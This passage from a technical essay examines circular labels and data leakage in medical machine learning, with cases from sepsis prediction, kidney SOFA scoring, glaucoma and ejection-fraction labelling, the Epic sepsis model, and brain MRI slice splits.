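Some rules do not fit the additive form. The kidney SOFA score is the higher of two partial scores, one from creatinine in the blood and the other from daily urine output. No sum of two separate curves can reproduce a maximum exactly. The best GAM reached a D² of 95%, compared with 25% for the remaining features. Most patients with critically high creatinine also produced very little urine, so creatinine alone determined the score in few cases, and its fitted curve matched the official steps less well. The 2021 formula also permits joint terms for pairs of features,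 which could represent this rule, but they add to the number of models to compare.

The kidney experiment with a black box was even less clear. The network agreed with 92.2% of the labels. According to the 2021 paper, the simplest student with the highest D², at 93%, used urine output and bilirubin, although bilirubin has no role in the kidney score. "Bilirubin" may be a misprint for "creatinine". If the text is correct as printed, the first step of the test picked a wrong feature, and Hagmann and Riezler identified creatinine and urine output because the other features went flat when both were present.

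A defining feature can also go undetected when it hardly varies among the cases that meet the rule's other conditions. Sepsis-3, the current consensus definition of sepsis, requires both a suspected infection and a SOFA score that indicates organ dysfunction, which Hagmann and colleagues set at 2 or more within 24 hours. In their data, suspected infection alone gave a D² of 98% and nullified the SOFA score. Only 522 of 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2, so infection alone predicted the label correctly 98.1% of the time. The test identifies the features that suffice to reproduce the labels in a given dataset, which may be fewer than the rule mentions.

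Conversely, a feature can pass both steps without being part of any labelling rule. If every ill patient in an archive came from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B, a column naming the hospital would reach a D² of 100% and nullify every other feature. Hagmann and colleagues argue that features that merely correlate strongly with the label do not nullify others, but this holds only if the correlation is imperfect. To tell a defining feature from a perfectly correlated one, the auditor needs to know how the labels were produced.

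Copies of a defining feature make the result even harder to interpret. If a dataset contains the same measurement twice, a GAM can divide the influence between the two columns in any proportion, which violates the assumption that only one set of curves fits the rule. If the second column is a noisy copy of the first and someone deletes the original, the fit will be good except near the cut-offs and other features will regain a little influence, the same pattern that partial circularity produces.

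All of this assumes the features have names and meanings. An image classifier receives pixels and a language model receives text, and a rule such as "malicious if the message contains a password request" does not correspond to any single pixel or character. An auditor has to guess the relevant property, compute it for every example, and add it to the candidate features. Surface-only baselines for text also start from such a guess.

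### What removing the defining feature can show

In tutorial slides on the test, Riezler and Hagmann recommend removing defining features, which they call circular features, from datasets and models. Removal is also the simplest check when a developer already suspects a particular feature. The developer can remove the feature in two ways, each of which tests something different.

Blanking a feature at test time shows how much an existing model relies on it, but the blank is itself a value, and often a misleading one. In the patent data, setting the citation features to zero means that no citations exist, which makes every document irrelevant under the labelling rule. A human expert who correctly applied the rule to the same false information would also get an F1 of 0%. Likewise, the network that received the average bilirubin value for every patient gave nearly everyone the same score, much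 as a copy of the rule should. These collapses are good evidence that the models depend on the defining features, but weaker evidence of how the models would perform in a hospital or patent office that marked missing information as missing.

Training a new model without the defining feature shows how well the other features predict the computed label. The new model's score is more useful than the original if the defining feature will not be available when the model is in use. For patents, the score dropped from 100% to 75.9% without the citations, which gives a rough idea of how much of the original score depended on them.

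A high score may still be circular after a column is removed, because the remaining columns may contain the same information in another form. The Mannheim data include both blood urea nitrogen and the ratio of blood urea nitrogen to creatinine. Dividing the first by the second gives creatinine, so it can still be calculated after the creatinine column is deleted. A neural network could learn to approximate this division, but an additive model that treats each column separately could easily miss it.

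Low accuracy after bilirubin is removed is equally hard to interpret. Bilirubin is real evidence about the liver, so a model without it may be worse at recognising liver failure as well as at reproducing the rule's labels. To find out how well a model detects liver failure, with or without bilirubin, a developer needs labels from a source other than the rule.

### Sepsis labels and physicians' judgement

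Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, collected such labels for the 620 Mannheim patients. Senior intensive care physicians used a questionnaire on a tablet to record each day whether they thought each patient had sepsis. For 127 patients, a second physician filled in the questionnaire independently, and the two physicians agreed very closely on whether sepsis was present (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

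The researchers then applied the Sepsis-3 rule, which requires a two-point rise in the SOFA score and a suspected infection, to the same patients' records and compared the computed labels with the physicians' labels day by day. The kappa coefficient was 0.34. Hagmann and Riezler rightly cite this as weak agreement, but a kappa does not translate directly into label validity. A kappa of 0.34 would mean 67% agreement if both methods found sepsis in half of the cases, but 88% if both found it in a tenth, because two methods that rarely find sepsis often agree by chance that it is absent.

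A later study from the same unit, *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022), analysed 7,291 questionnaires. Measured against the physicians' judgement, Sepsis-3 and its predecessor both identified around 70% of sepsis cases and correctly ruled out sepsis in 92% of cases without it. For the onset of sepsis, the figures were about 55% and 83%. A model that copied either rule perfectly would therefore miss about three in ten of the sepsis cases that the physicians recognised.

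The number of published models with this problem is less certain. Hagmann and Riezler report that all but one of 22 studies on predicting sepsis computed their labels from a consensus definition. The exception is the Mannheim study by Schamoni and colleagues. The count comes from a systematic review by Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, in which twelve studies used criteria related to the older Sepsis-2 definition and nine used Sepsis-3.

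That count describes the labels, but circularity also depends on the models' inputs. Hagmann and Riezler argue that the datasets contain all the defining measurements, but not every model necessarily used them. According to the review's tables, four studies used only vital signs such as heart rate and temperature. For the three of these with Sepsis-2 labels, the inputs still covered much of the rule, since three of the four signs of inflammation in that definition are vital signs. The fourth used Sepsis-3, which also relies on laboratory measurements such as bilirubin and creatinine, so its inputs covered less of the rule. Many of the studies also predicted sepsis hours in advance, which makes the link between inputs and labels less direct.

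The study with the highest AUC in the review, 0.99, based its labels partly on five consecutive hours of inflammation signs. Its model used vital signs and laboratory values up to the onset of sepsis. Circularity could plausibly explain the score, but the review contains no test of this. Moor and colleagues note that no study had yet measured whether circularity occurred in sepsis prediction or how much it mattered. They consider its practical importance open to doubt, because early hospital trials of such systems had reported promising reductions in deaths. Rebuilding the labels to investigate would be difficult, because 19 of the 21 studies with computed labels did not publish the code that produced them.

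With physicians' labels, one can at least discover something that contradicts the rule. A linear model that Schamoni and colleagues trained on such labels associated a high platelet count with a greater risk of sepsis, whereas the SOFA score treats a low count as a sign of organ failure. Other research had found that high counts before the onset of sepsis can worsen inflammation. Training on Sepsis-3 labels would have pushed the model towards associating low counts with sepsis. The finding is tentative, though, since only 200 of the patients had sepsis and correlated inputs make a linear model's weights hard to interpret.

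These labels are not entirely independent of the inputs either. Moor and colleagues point out that physicians diagnose sepsis from the same vital signs and laboratory values, so some circularity may remain in a less explicit form. It is also unclear how the physicians approached the task, because Schamoni and colleagues write that they were told to use their own expertise and not to apply guidelines strictly, while Lindner and colleagues write that they had no instructions. Hagmann and Riezler reply that any remaining circularity must be minimal, given a kappa of only 0.34. That figure rules out that the physicians simply applied Sepsis-3, but they could have followed a different, unwritten rule based on the same measurements. The circularity test could help settle this. If a GAM with a few of those measurements reproduced the physicians' labels with a D² near 100%, those labels would be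 little more independent of the inputs than computed ones.

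## When is a label measured on the input itself a fair target?

Developers often have good reasons to compute a label from the same scan or blood sample that the model receives, but the resulting accuracy supports some claims better than others. A score of 98% can be good evidence that a program measures the heart's pumping as a cardiologist would, but weak evidence of how many patients with heart failure it would find.

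| Input and label | What a high score can support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heart ultrasound, labelled with the ejection fraction measured on it | The program automates the measurement | It detects heart failure |
| Photograph of the retina, labelled by a cut-off on the optic nerve's appearance in it | It finds nerves that look this way | It detects glaucoma |
| The same photograph, labelled by a separate scanner | The photograph carries information about what the scanner measures | It detects glaucoma |
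| Hospital records up to now, labelled by later values of the same measurements | It forecasts those values | It warns doctors of something they don't yet know |

### When the measurement itself is the target

Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. To measure it on an echocardiogram, an ultrasound video of the heart, a sonographer or cardiologist traces the ventricle's outline where it is fullest and where it is emptiest. Software converts the outlines into volumes and computes

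ejection fraction = (largest volume − smallest volume) / largest volume.

A ventricle that holds 120 millilitres when full and 54 after contracting has an ejection fraction of 55%.

This number is a fair target for a neural network trained to predict it from the video, even though the label depends entirely on the input. Doctors want the number itself, and the network does not receive the outlines from which the software computes it. The network has to find the walls of the ventricle in the pixels, the task that takes up the sonographer's time. If a developer also gave it the two volumes, it could score perfectly by learning a subtraction and a division, without saving anyone any work.

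The natural benchmark for a network's accuracy is how closely two experts agree on new patients. Tracing is imprecise, and recording the smallest volume as 60 millilitres instead of 54 lowers the ejection fraction from 55% to 50%. Suppose two cardiologists who trace the same videos typically differ by five percentage points. If a network typically comes within one point of the first cardiologist's values, it has probably learned that cardiologist's habits or is using information it should not have, such as a percentage that the ultrasound machine saved in a corner of the image. The smaller difference does not mean the network is five times as good as the second cardiologist.

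Comparing the network with experts also cannot reveal errors that are already in the video. If the ultrasound beam crosses the ventricle at a slant, the ventricle looks too short, and the cardiologist and the network will both underestimate its volume. A magnetic resonance scan of the same heart could expose the error because it doesn't depend on the probe's angle.

None of this shows that the network detects heart failure. Roughly half of people with heart failure have an ejection fraction in or near the normal range, because a stiff ventricle can fill poorly and still pump out a normal share of its blood. A hospital that used a low ejection fraction as its only sign of the disease would miss most of these patients, even if the network measured ejection fraction perfectly.

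### When the measurement stands in for a disease

Glaucoma slowly destroys the optic nerve, which causes loss of parts of the field of vision. In a photograph of the retina, the nerve appears as a pale disc with a hollow, the cup, at its centre. The cup widens as nerve fibres die, so graders estimate the ratio of the cup's diameter to the disc's. A developer could label a photograph "glaucoma" if this ratio is 0.7 or more.

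An invented screening programme shows how much this label can differ from the true diagnosis. Of 1,000 people, 30 have glaucoma. The ratio is at least 0.7 in 18 of them and in 29 of the 970 people without glaucoma. The label is therefore correct for 18 + 941 = 959 people, a label validity of 95.9%. A network that reproduces every label scores 100% against the labels, but it misses 12 of the 30 people with glaucoma, and 29 of the 47 people it refers to a specialist are healthy. Classifying everyone as healthy would be correct about glaucoma more often, for 97% of people.

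The network may still be useful for finding large cups, which a specialist would want to examine. To claim that it finds glaucoma, its developer needs evidence such as visual field tests or photographs from later years, because the cup-to-disc ratio misclassifies some people and can't be used on its own to identify them.

Some of those errors are systematic. People with naturally large discs also tend to have large cups, even when their nerves are healthy. Suppose the cut-off catches 60% of glaucoma cases regardless of disc size, but also labels 10% of healthy people with large discs and 3% of other healthy people "glaucoma". If 3% of each group has glaucoma, a positive label means a 38% chance of the disease for people with ordinary discs and a 16% chance for people with large ones. A network that copies the labels perfectly will have 100% accuracy against them in both groups.

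This is an instance of label bias. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) analyse label bias with causal diagrams in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. They call the available label a proxy for the construct and ask whether the relationship between the two differs across groups. Their graphical criterion for proxies that the construct causes, as nerve damage causes a wide cup, is that once we know the construct, also knowing someone's group should not help us predict the proxy. Disc size violates this criterion because it affects the ratio directly, even without disease.

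Mhasawade and colleagues focus on whether a given model score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in every group, a property known as sufficiency. A model can have this property for the proxy but not for the construct. The American health-cost model described earlier is an example. Researchers found its bias against Black patients only because they had a second measure of health, the number of active chronic conditions. Developers who respond to a biased proxy by fitting a separate model to each group can make the problem worse, since each model then fits the faulty labels more closely.

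A second proxy can reveal a problem more easily than it can rule one out. If the construct causes the second proxy, and group membership has no separate effect on it, unequal results on the proxy imply unequal results on the construct. Equal results are less informative because noise in the proxy can hide a difference. For glaucoma, the second proxy might be a visual-field test, as long as disc size does not affect performance on it.

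Classifying amyloid scans can involve both kinds of claim. In amyloid PET, a patient receives a radioactive tracer that binds to amyloid plaques in the brain, a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease. Software divides the average uptake in parts of the cortex by the uptake in a reference region, often the cerebellum, and researchers call the scan positive if the ratio exceeds a cut-off, such as 1.11 for the tracer florbetapir. If a network given the scan matches these labels almost perfectly, its developer can claim that it reproduces the software's output. That could be useful if the usual calculation also requires a magnetic resonance scan to locate the brain regions, but it is a smaller achievement than replacing a person's tracing, since software already does the calculation.

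The claim that the network detects plaques needs evidence about the 1.11 cut-off, for instance from autopsies of people who had the scan shortly before they died. The claim that it detects dementia due to Alzheimer's disease needs further evidence, because many older people have plaques without dementia. There can therefore be good evidence for one of these claims and hardly any for another, even though the near-perfect score is the same.

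### When another instrument supplies the label

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to measure the depth of the retina's layers. It gives the thickness, in micrometres, of the layer of nerve fibres that glaucoma destroys. Suppose a developer takes a photograph and an OCT scan of each eye, labels the photograph "thin" if the OCT thickness is below a cut-off, and trains a network on the photographs alone.

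Here the labelling rule uses a number that is not among the inputs and that a flat photograph doesn't directly show, so the network cannot recover the rule by finding the right column or repeating a calculation on the pixels. If it predicts well for new patients, the photographs must contain visible signs that go with a thin layer. This result is more informative than a match with the cup-to-disc labels, and it is useful for clinics that own a camera but no OCT scanner.

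A separate instrument also makes some of the label's errors unpredictable, like the clerk's typing errors in the earlier example. If random faults in the OCT device make 5% of the labels wrong, a score of 99% would suggest that the network had got information about the labels some other way, perhaps from photographs of the same patients in the training data.

Other label errors can still be predicted from the photograph. Very short-sighted people have longer eyeballs, and OCT often measures their nerve fibre layer as thin even though the nerve is healthy. Short-sighted eyes also look distinctive in photographs, so a network can learn to label them "thin", and the benchmark will count those labels as correct. Using a second instrument therefore prevents the network from just repeating the labelling calculation, but it doesn't guarantee that label errors are independent of the input.

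The OCT label is also still a proxy for glaucoma. Some people are born with thin layers, and others lose much of a thick layer before they fall below the cut-off. How independent a label is of the input is a separate question from how well it matches the disease. Using the OCT scanner improves that match only to the extent that its measurement is a better sign of glaucoma than the cup-to-disc ratio.

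### When the label comes from later values

In forecasting, the labelling rule uses measurements taken after the model makes its prediction. Acute kidney injury is a typical target. A widely used definition includes a rise in blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, of at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours. A model that predicts this rise from earlier values can be wrong because the patient's creatinine may fall instead, and to that extent the label is independent of the input.

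But a label measured later can still depend heavily on values the model already has. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 1.00 on Monday morning, 1.28 on Tuesday morning and 1.31 on Tuesday evening. At noon on Tuesday, a model could correctly predict kidney injury several hours ahead, but its inputs would already contain 0.28 of the 0.30 rise required for the label, so the prediction would be partly circular.

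A simple calculation shows how much of a score such persistence can account for. Suppose a measurement's present and future values follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, and the rule labels a patient "high" if the future value is above the median. A predictor that assumes each patient will stay on the same side of the median is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

When a label records whether a later measurement is above its median, a predictor can assume that the later value will fall on the same side as the current one. If the two values are jointly normal with correlation r, this predictor is right 90% of the time when r is 0.95, as it might be for values an hour apart, and 67% of the time when r is 0.5. A forecasting model should therefore be compared with a predictor that carries the last value or trend forward. Leaving out patients who already meet the label's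 criteria when the forecast begins also helps.

Hospital records create a further difficulty because they contain what doctors did as well as what they measured. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this problem for the Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used in American hospitals. The model uses a form of logistic regression to score each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The researchers tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%).

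They labelled a stay as sepsis if it met either of two official definitions. One, from the agency that runs Medicare, requires two signs of systemic inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other, and sepsis begins when the later condition is met. If the inflammation appears at 10:00 and the organ dysfunction at 14:00, a model that predicts at noon already has the signs of inflammation, one of the two conditions, in its inputs.

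For each stay, Kamran and colleagues took the highest score the model had given up to a certain point. They then moved that point earlier, first to exclude scores given after sepsis had begun, then to exclude those given after doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Such orders suggest that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and in 84.8% of the sepsis cases at least one came before the patient met the definition.

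| Scores included | AUC | Precision of alerts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first treatment or test order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

For much of each stay, the model in the first row had access to the measurements that define the label. The second row tests whether the model can forecast the label. The third comes closest to testing what matters in a hospital, whether the model warns doctors of sepsis they have not noticed. In that row, 5% of alerts concerned patients who developed sepsis, about the same as the rate among all patients, so an alert gave doctors no useful information.

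Using each patient's highest score may explain part of the difference between the rows. The median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the others, which is about 804 and 258 scores at one every 20 minutes. If all the scores were independent random numbers, the highest would fall in the longer stay with probability 804 / (804 + 258), giving an AUC of 0.76. The effect is much weaker with real scores because they change little in 20 minutes, but it still favours the model in the first row.

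The effect may be reversed in the other two rows. Patients met the sepsis criteria a median of five hours after admission, which left the model little time to give them a high score. Patients without sepsis had far more chances to get one if their scores ran until discharge. This could explain why the last AUC is slightly below 0.5, so 0.62 and 0.47 may understate how well the model ranks patients at any given moment.

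A comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders, helps to separate these influences. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from having less data and less time, which affected both models. The Epic model's additional loss of 0.06 is consistent with it relying on doctors' actions, since antibiotics are among its inputs.

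The AUC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.53 when the researchers excluded only scores that came after a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they excluded only those that came after an order for fluids. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. The labelling rule may also contribute. Under the other official definition, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a blood culture followed by several days of antibiotics indicates a serious infection, so doctors' orders are part of the definition.

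Such a rule also limits what any evaluation can show. A patient whose sepsis no doctor suspects might never get a culture, and the rule would then label that patient negative. A model that caught the case would be marked wrong. Kamran and colleagues acknowledge that past records make it hard to tell which patients doctors would otherwise have missed. Their study covers only one hospital, but it shows that an AUC of 0.87 over whole stays is almost no evidence of early warning.

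Clinicians' views provide evidence about when sepsis begins that doesn't depend on the labelling rule. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). With that average gap, a model that correctly predicted the label six hours in advance would still raise its alarm an hour after clinicians wanted to begin treatment. However, the survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians may be quicker to treat a patient described in a sepsis survey than one on a busy ward.

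### Incorporation bias

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests use the term "incorporation bias" for the circularity that arises when the result of the test under study, the index test, forms part of the reference standard for who has the disease. Suppose a panel of cardiologists uses each patient's result on a blood test to help diagnose heart failure, and a study then measures the test's accuracy against those diagnoses. The test will look more accurate than it is because the diagnoses were partly based on its results.

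When a fixed rule combines the index test with other findings to make the diagnosis, we can calculate exactly how this affects the test's measured accuracy. If the rule diagnoses the disease when either the index test or a second test is positive, the index test cannot have a false positive, so its specificity (the share of people without the diagnosis who test negative) is 100%. If the rule requires both tests to be positive, the index test cannot have a false negative, so its sensitivity (the share of people with the diagnosis who test positive) is 100%. Both results hold even if the index test is a coin toss. Sepsis-3 requires both of its conditions, so either condition used alone as a test has 100% sensitivity.

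Reviewers who assess diagnostic studies often use the checklist *QUADAS-2* (2022), which includes two relevant questions about the reference standard. The first is whether the standard is likely to classify the disease correctly. This matters because estimates of accuracy assume that the standard is perfect and count every disagreement as an error by the index test. The second is whether the person who interpreted the reference standard did so without knowing the index test's result.

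That second question is about blinding. It suits a radiologist, who might see what she expects to see, but it fits computed labels badly. A rule that takes the index test as an input depends on that test more completely than any radiologist's opinion could, yet a reviewer might decide that the question is irrelevant because a program applies the cut-off and there is no one to blind.

*QUADAS-2* also covers a less direct way for a test to influence its own reference standard. In one study of D-dimer, a blood test for clots in the lungs, patients with a positive result had a lung scan, while researchers only followed up those with a negative result. Follow-up can miss a clot, and the study then counts a false negative as a true negative and overestimates both sensitivity and specificity. Hospital records have the same structure when a doctor's suspicion determines who gets the tests that the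 labelling rule needs.

The successor to this checklist, *Quadas-3* (2026), has reviewers describe an ideal trial of the test and judge each estimate of accuracy separately instead of giving one verdict per study. Separate judgments suit the sepsis evaluation in Michigan, where the same model, tested on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 for three different questions.

For prediction models, the corresponding tool is PROBAST, which dates from 2019. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated it to cover machine learning, after three rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting. The relevant question was originally "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?", as reproduced in *Supplementary material 3 PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool) statement*. It is now "Were outcome assessments made without use or knowledge of predictor data?"

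The older question is about how researchers define the outcome, and the newer one is about how they establish it in each case. The Mannheim physicians' sepsis labels could pass the older question, because the physicians used no formal definition that listed the model's inputs. But the physicians saw the vital signs and blood values that a model would receive, so their labels fail the newer one. A label computed from those values by the Sepsis-3 rule fails both.

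Ejection fraction also gets a "no" on the new question, because the person who measures it uses the same video that the network receives. The question alone therefore can't distinguish this fair target from the circular sepsis label. Under Moons and colleagues' instructions, a "no" signals possible bias, but assessors don't have to rate the risk as high. They also rate separately whether the outcome matches the model's intended use. Ejection fraction is the right outcome for a network meant to measure it, but not for one meant to diagnose heart failure.

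The tool also includes a question about whether the predictors are available when the model is meant to be used. That question would catch the use of examiners' citations in patent search. It could easily miss the problem with the Epic model, because an antibiotic order is available to the model as soon as a doctor enters it, even though the doctor already knows about it. Another question covers the time between predictors and outcome, but the Michigan study suggests that assessors should also ask what the model's users already know when they use it.

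### Is every diagnosis computed from observations?

A critic might reply that computed labels are no different in kind from real diagnoses. A physician who diagnoses sepsis also starts from temperature, blood values and the patient's appearance, and ends with a yes or no. If every diagnosis is some function of observations, a published cut-off just has the advantage that other people can check it.

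The premise is right, and it explains why the physicians' labels failed the newer PROBAST question. But it leaves out whether anything beyond the rule's own inputs could show that a label is wrong. A physician who diagnoses sepsis on Monday may withdraw the diagnosis on Wednesday, when the cultures are negative and a scan reveals a different illness. The diagnosis was a claim about the patient's condition, so later evidence could contradict it. If a developer treats "bilirubin above 1.2" as the whole meaning of the label, the label makes no claim about the liver, so no scan or later event can show that it is wrong.

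This reply is hardest to defend for a disorder that seems to be defined by a cut-off. Hyperkalaemia, for example, means too much potassium in the blood, and a laboratory might report it whenever the measured value exceeds 5.5 millimoles per litre. The rule looks like the definition, so the label might seem impossible to get wrong.

A blood test can report high potassium when the level in the patient's body is normal. A common cause is that red blood cells burst during or after the blood draw. They contain much more potassium than the fluid around them, so the potassium leaks out and raises the measured value. A second, carefully drawn sample will show that the patient's level is normal. The disorder is a high level in the patient, and the reported number is only evidence of it, even though both use the same unit and cut-off.

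Suppose a classifier's inputs include the printed potassium value, and repeat samples confirm 98% of the labels. The classifier will match the labels almost perfectly and be right about patients' potassium about 98% of the time. This shows that the label is accurate, but the classifier adds nothing, since anyone could compare the printed value with 5.5. A circular label therefore makes the score uninformative about the model, even when the label is nearly always correct.

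If the classifier instead receives only an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, the same blood result becomes a fair target. Potassium affects the heart's rhythm, but the recording contains no potassium value to copy. High accuracy on new patients would show that the classifier can detect high potassium from the recording, which could be useful before the laboratory result is ready.

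Doctors worry about potassium mainly because it can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and even a perfectly measured value is only a proxy for that risk. Some patients with long-standing kidney disease tolerate levels that would endanger others. If every measurement were accurate, records of which patients developed rhythm disturbances could still show that 5.5 is too low or too high a cut-off for identifying patients at risk.

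*QUADAS-2* uses urinary tract infection as an example to separate these two problems. Laboratories usually diagnose it by growing bacteria from a urine sample, but they differ in how many bacteria count as a positive result. A study can apply its chosen threshold without error, and so be free of bias, but still identify a different condition from the one its readers have in mind.

A label measured on the input is a fair target when that measurement defines the category. If a health survey defines obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more, then a person with an index of 31 is obese in the survey's sense, barring errors in measuring height or weight. A classifier that receives both measurements and reports obesity is doing arithmetic, and a score of 100% confirms that it does the arithmetic correctly. The claim that obese people need treatment, however, is about health, and body mass index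 can be a misleading measure of that.

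## How much accuracy in medical imaging comes from shared patients and hospitals?

Even with correct labels, a test score is untrustworthy if the test images come from the same patients or hospitals as the training images. Researchers can measure this effect directly by training a network twice from the same collection of images, changing only how they divide the images into training and test sets. With brain scans, putting slices from the same person in both sets has raised test accuracy by 25 to 55 percentage points. The effect of sharing a hospital is harder to isolate, because a new hospital also has different patients and may label its images differently.

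### Why slices of one scan are near-copies

An MRI scanner records the head or chest as a stack of thin slices. In the brain datasets discussed below, the slices are about a millimetre apart after processing. The fluid-filled ventricles in the middle of the brain are several centimetres long, so their outline hardly changes from one slice to the next. Neighbouring slices also share the pattern of the brain's folds, the tilt of the head, any blur from movement and the scanner's characteristic noise.

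Many developers nevertheless treat each slice as a separate image. Networks for flat images need less computing power than networks for whole volumes, and slicing turns 200 scans into thousands of training examples. But if they divide the slices at random between training and test sets, a network can succeed by recognising patients, as in the invented archive described earlier.

Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, tested how shared patients affect accuracy, using MRI films of the beating heart from 45 people, each of whom had one of two forms of heart failure, a thickened left ventricle, or a healthy heart. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to tell the four groups apart. The network misclassified 2.06% of the test images when the test set was a random tenth of all the images, and 46.80% when the test images came from people absent from the training set.

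They then trained the network to name the person instead of the disease. It got 1.53% of the images wrong, although it had to choose among 45 people rather than four groups. Recognising the patient was therefore easier than recognising the disease, and it was enough to get the disease right. Heat maps for the network's worst errors supported this, since the areas that most influenced its answers lay around the heart, not in it.

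The 46.80% figure is imprecise because the test set contained only one person from each group, so one unusual heart could change it considerably. On a simpler task with two groups and two test patients, nine networks had error rates from 14% to 54%, depending on the network and on whether the researchers added altered copies of the training images. Even so, the gap between 46.80% and 2.06% is far too large for the choice of network to explain.

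### Brain scans and the randomised-label control

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough experiment, in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. They used scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, people recently diagnosed with Parkinson's disease, and healthy volunteers. They kept the eight slices with the most varied grey levels from each scan and trained three networks that had been pretrained on other images. One was ResNet-18. The other two were versions of VGG16, one with only its last layers retrained and one with all its layers retrained.

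They tested every network by cross-validation under two kinds of split. The first kept all of a person's slices together, in either the training set or the test set. The second pooled the slices and divided them at random, so that for each test slice, on average about six of the same person's seven other slices were in the training set. They chose settings such as the learning rate using only the training part of each split, so that this choice did not add a further leak.

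The table gives the range of test accuracy across the three networks. Guessing would score about 50% in every row.

| Dataset | People | People kept apart | Slices divided at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
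| Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

When no person's slices appeared in both the training and test sets, the networks detected Alzheimer's disease better than chance, but not Parkinson's. When the slices were divided at random, the two diseases looked equally easy to detect. A reader who saw only the random-split results in the right-hand column could not tell a weak detector from one that detects nothing.

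Reducing the OASIS dataset from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy from about 67% to 55% when the training and test sets contained different people, as expected with less training data. Under the random split, the same reduction raised accuracy from about 97% to 99%, perhaps because a network can tell 34 people apart more easily than 200. Small datasets are common in clinical research, so the studies with the least evidence about a disease may report the highest accuracy.

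For the control in the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 people a random label, "patient" or "healthy", and applied it to all of that person's slices. Nothing in a brain scan can predict a random label for someone new, and accuracy was about 50% when no person had slices in both the training and test sets. It was about 95% under the random split, which put slices from the same person in both sets. The networks could only reach this score by recognising people from their training slices and returning the labels those slices carried. Recognition alone can therefore produce nearly the whole score that the networks reached with real diagnoses.

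Other developers could use this control on their own data with one more training run, provided they randomise labels by person and not by slice. If each slice had its own random label, other slices from the same person would not help predict it, so accuracy would be about 50% under either split and the fault would go unnoticed. The control shows only how much recognition *could* contribute. To find out how much a real score depends on shared patients, a developer has to keep the true labels and compare the two splits.

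The size of that difference depends partly on how well the network learns to recognize the disease. The networks fitted their training data much better than the test data, and ResNet-18 reached 100% accuracy on the training sets for OASIS, ADNI and PPMI. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this overfitting might have raised accuracy on new people and narrowed the gap. They cite Wen and colleagues, who used 666 people from ADNI and found a smaller but still large difference. Accuracy was 79% when no person's slices appeared in both the training and test sets, and 100% when they could appear in both.

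Published studies had already made this mistake. Hon and Khan had reported 96.25% accuracy for the same 200 people from OASIS, and their published code confirmed that they had divided the data by slice. On those scans, the VGG16 networks of Yagis and colleagues scored 66% when no person's slices appeared in both the training and test data, and up to 97% when slices from the same person could appear in both. Yagis and colleagues identified nine studies, including Hon and Khan's, that had clearly mixed slices in this way and reported accuracies from 90% to almost 100%.

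### How common the fault still is

Later reviews suggest that Alzheimer's researchers have become more careful about shared patients but still rarely test their models on independent data. In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) checked whether 44 studies kept each person's data on one side of the split, tested on an independent dataset, and controlled for other influences such as age, sex and scanner. Only two studies did all three.

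The other 42 studies did not necessarily have the same patients in their training and test data. In 27 of the 44, the researchers confirmed that they had kept patients separate. But only seven studies tested on an independent dataset, and only eight fully controlled for other influences. Young and colleagues rated six studies at high risk of leakage because they had divided scans by slice or region, had no held-out data, or had several other serious weaknesses.

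Accuracy averaged 78.5% in the 27 low-risk studies, 91.3% in the 11 whose methods were unclear, and 97.1% in the six high-risk ones. The pattern fits the experiment on brain slices, but it is weaker evidence because the studies also differed in their data and tasks. Young and colleagues note that nobody has validated their risk categories and that assigning them required some judgement. The clearest example in their review, a fall in accuracy from 94% to 66% when no person's images were in both the training and test sets, comes from Yagis and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

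They report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The earlier period contains only three studies, two of them high-risk. The later figure is more informative and suggests that dividing scans by slice is no longer normal practice in this field.

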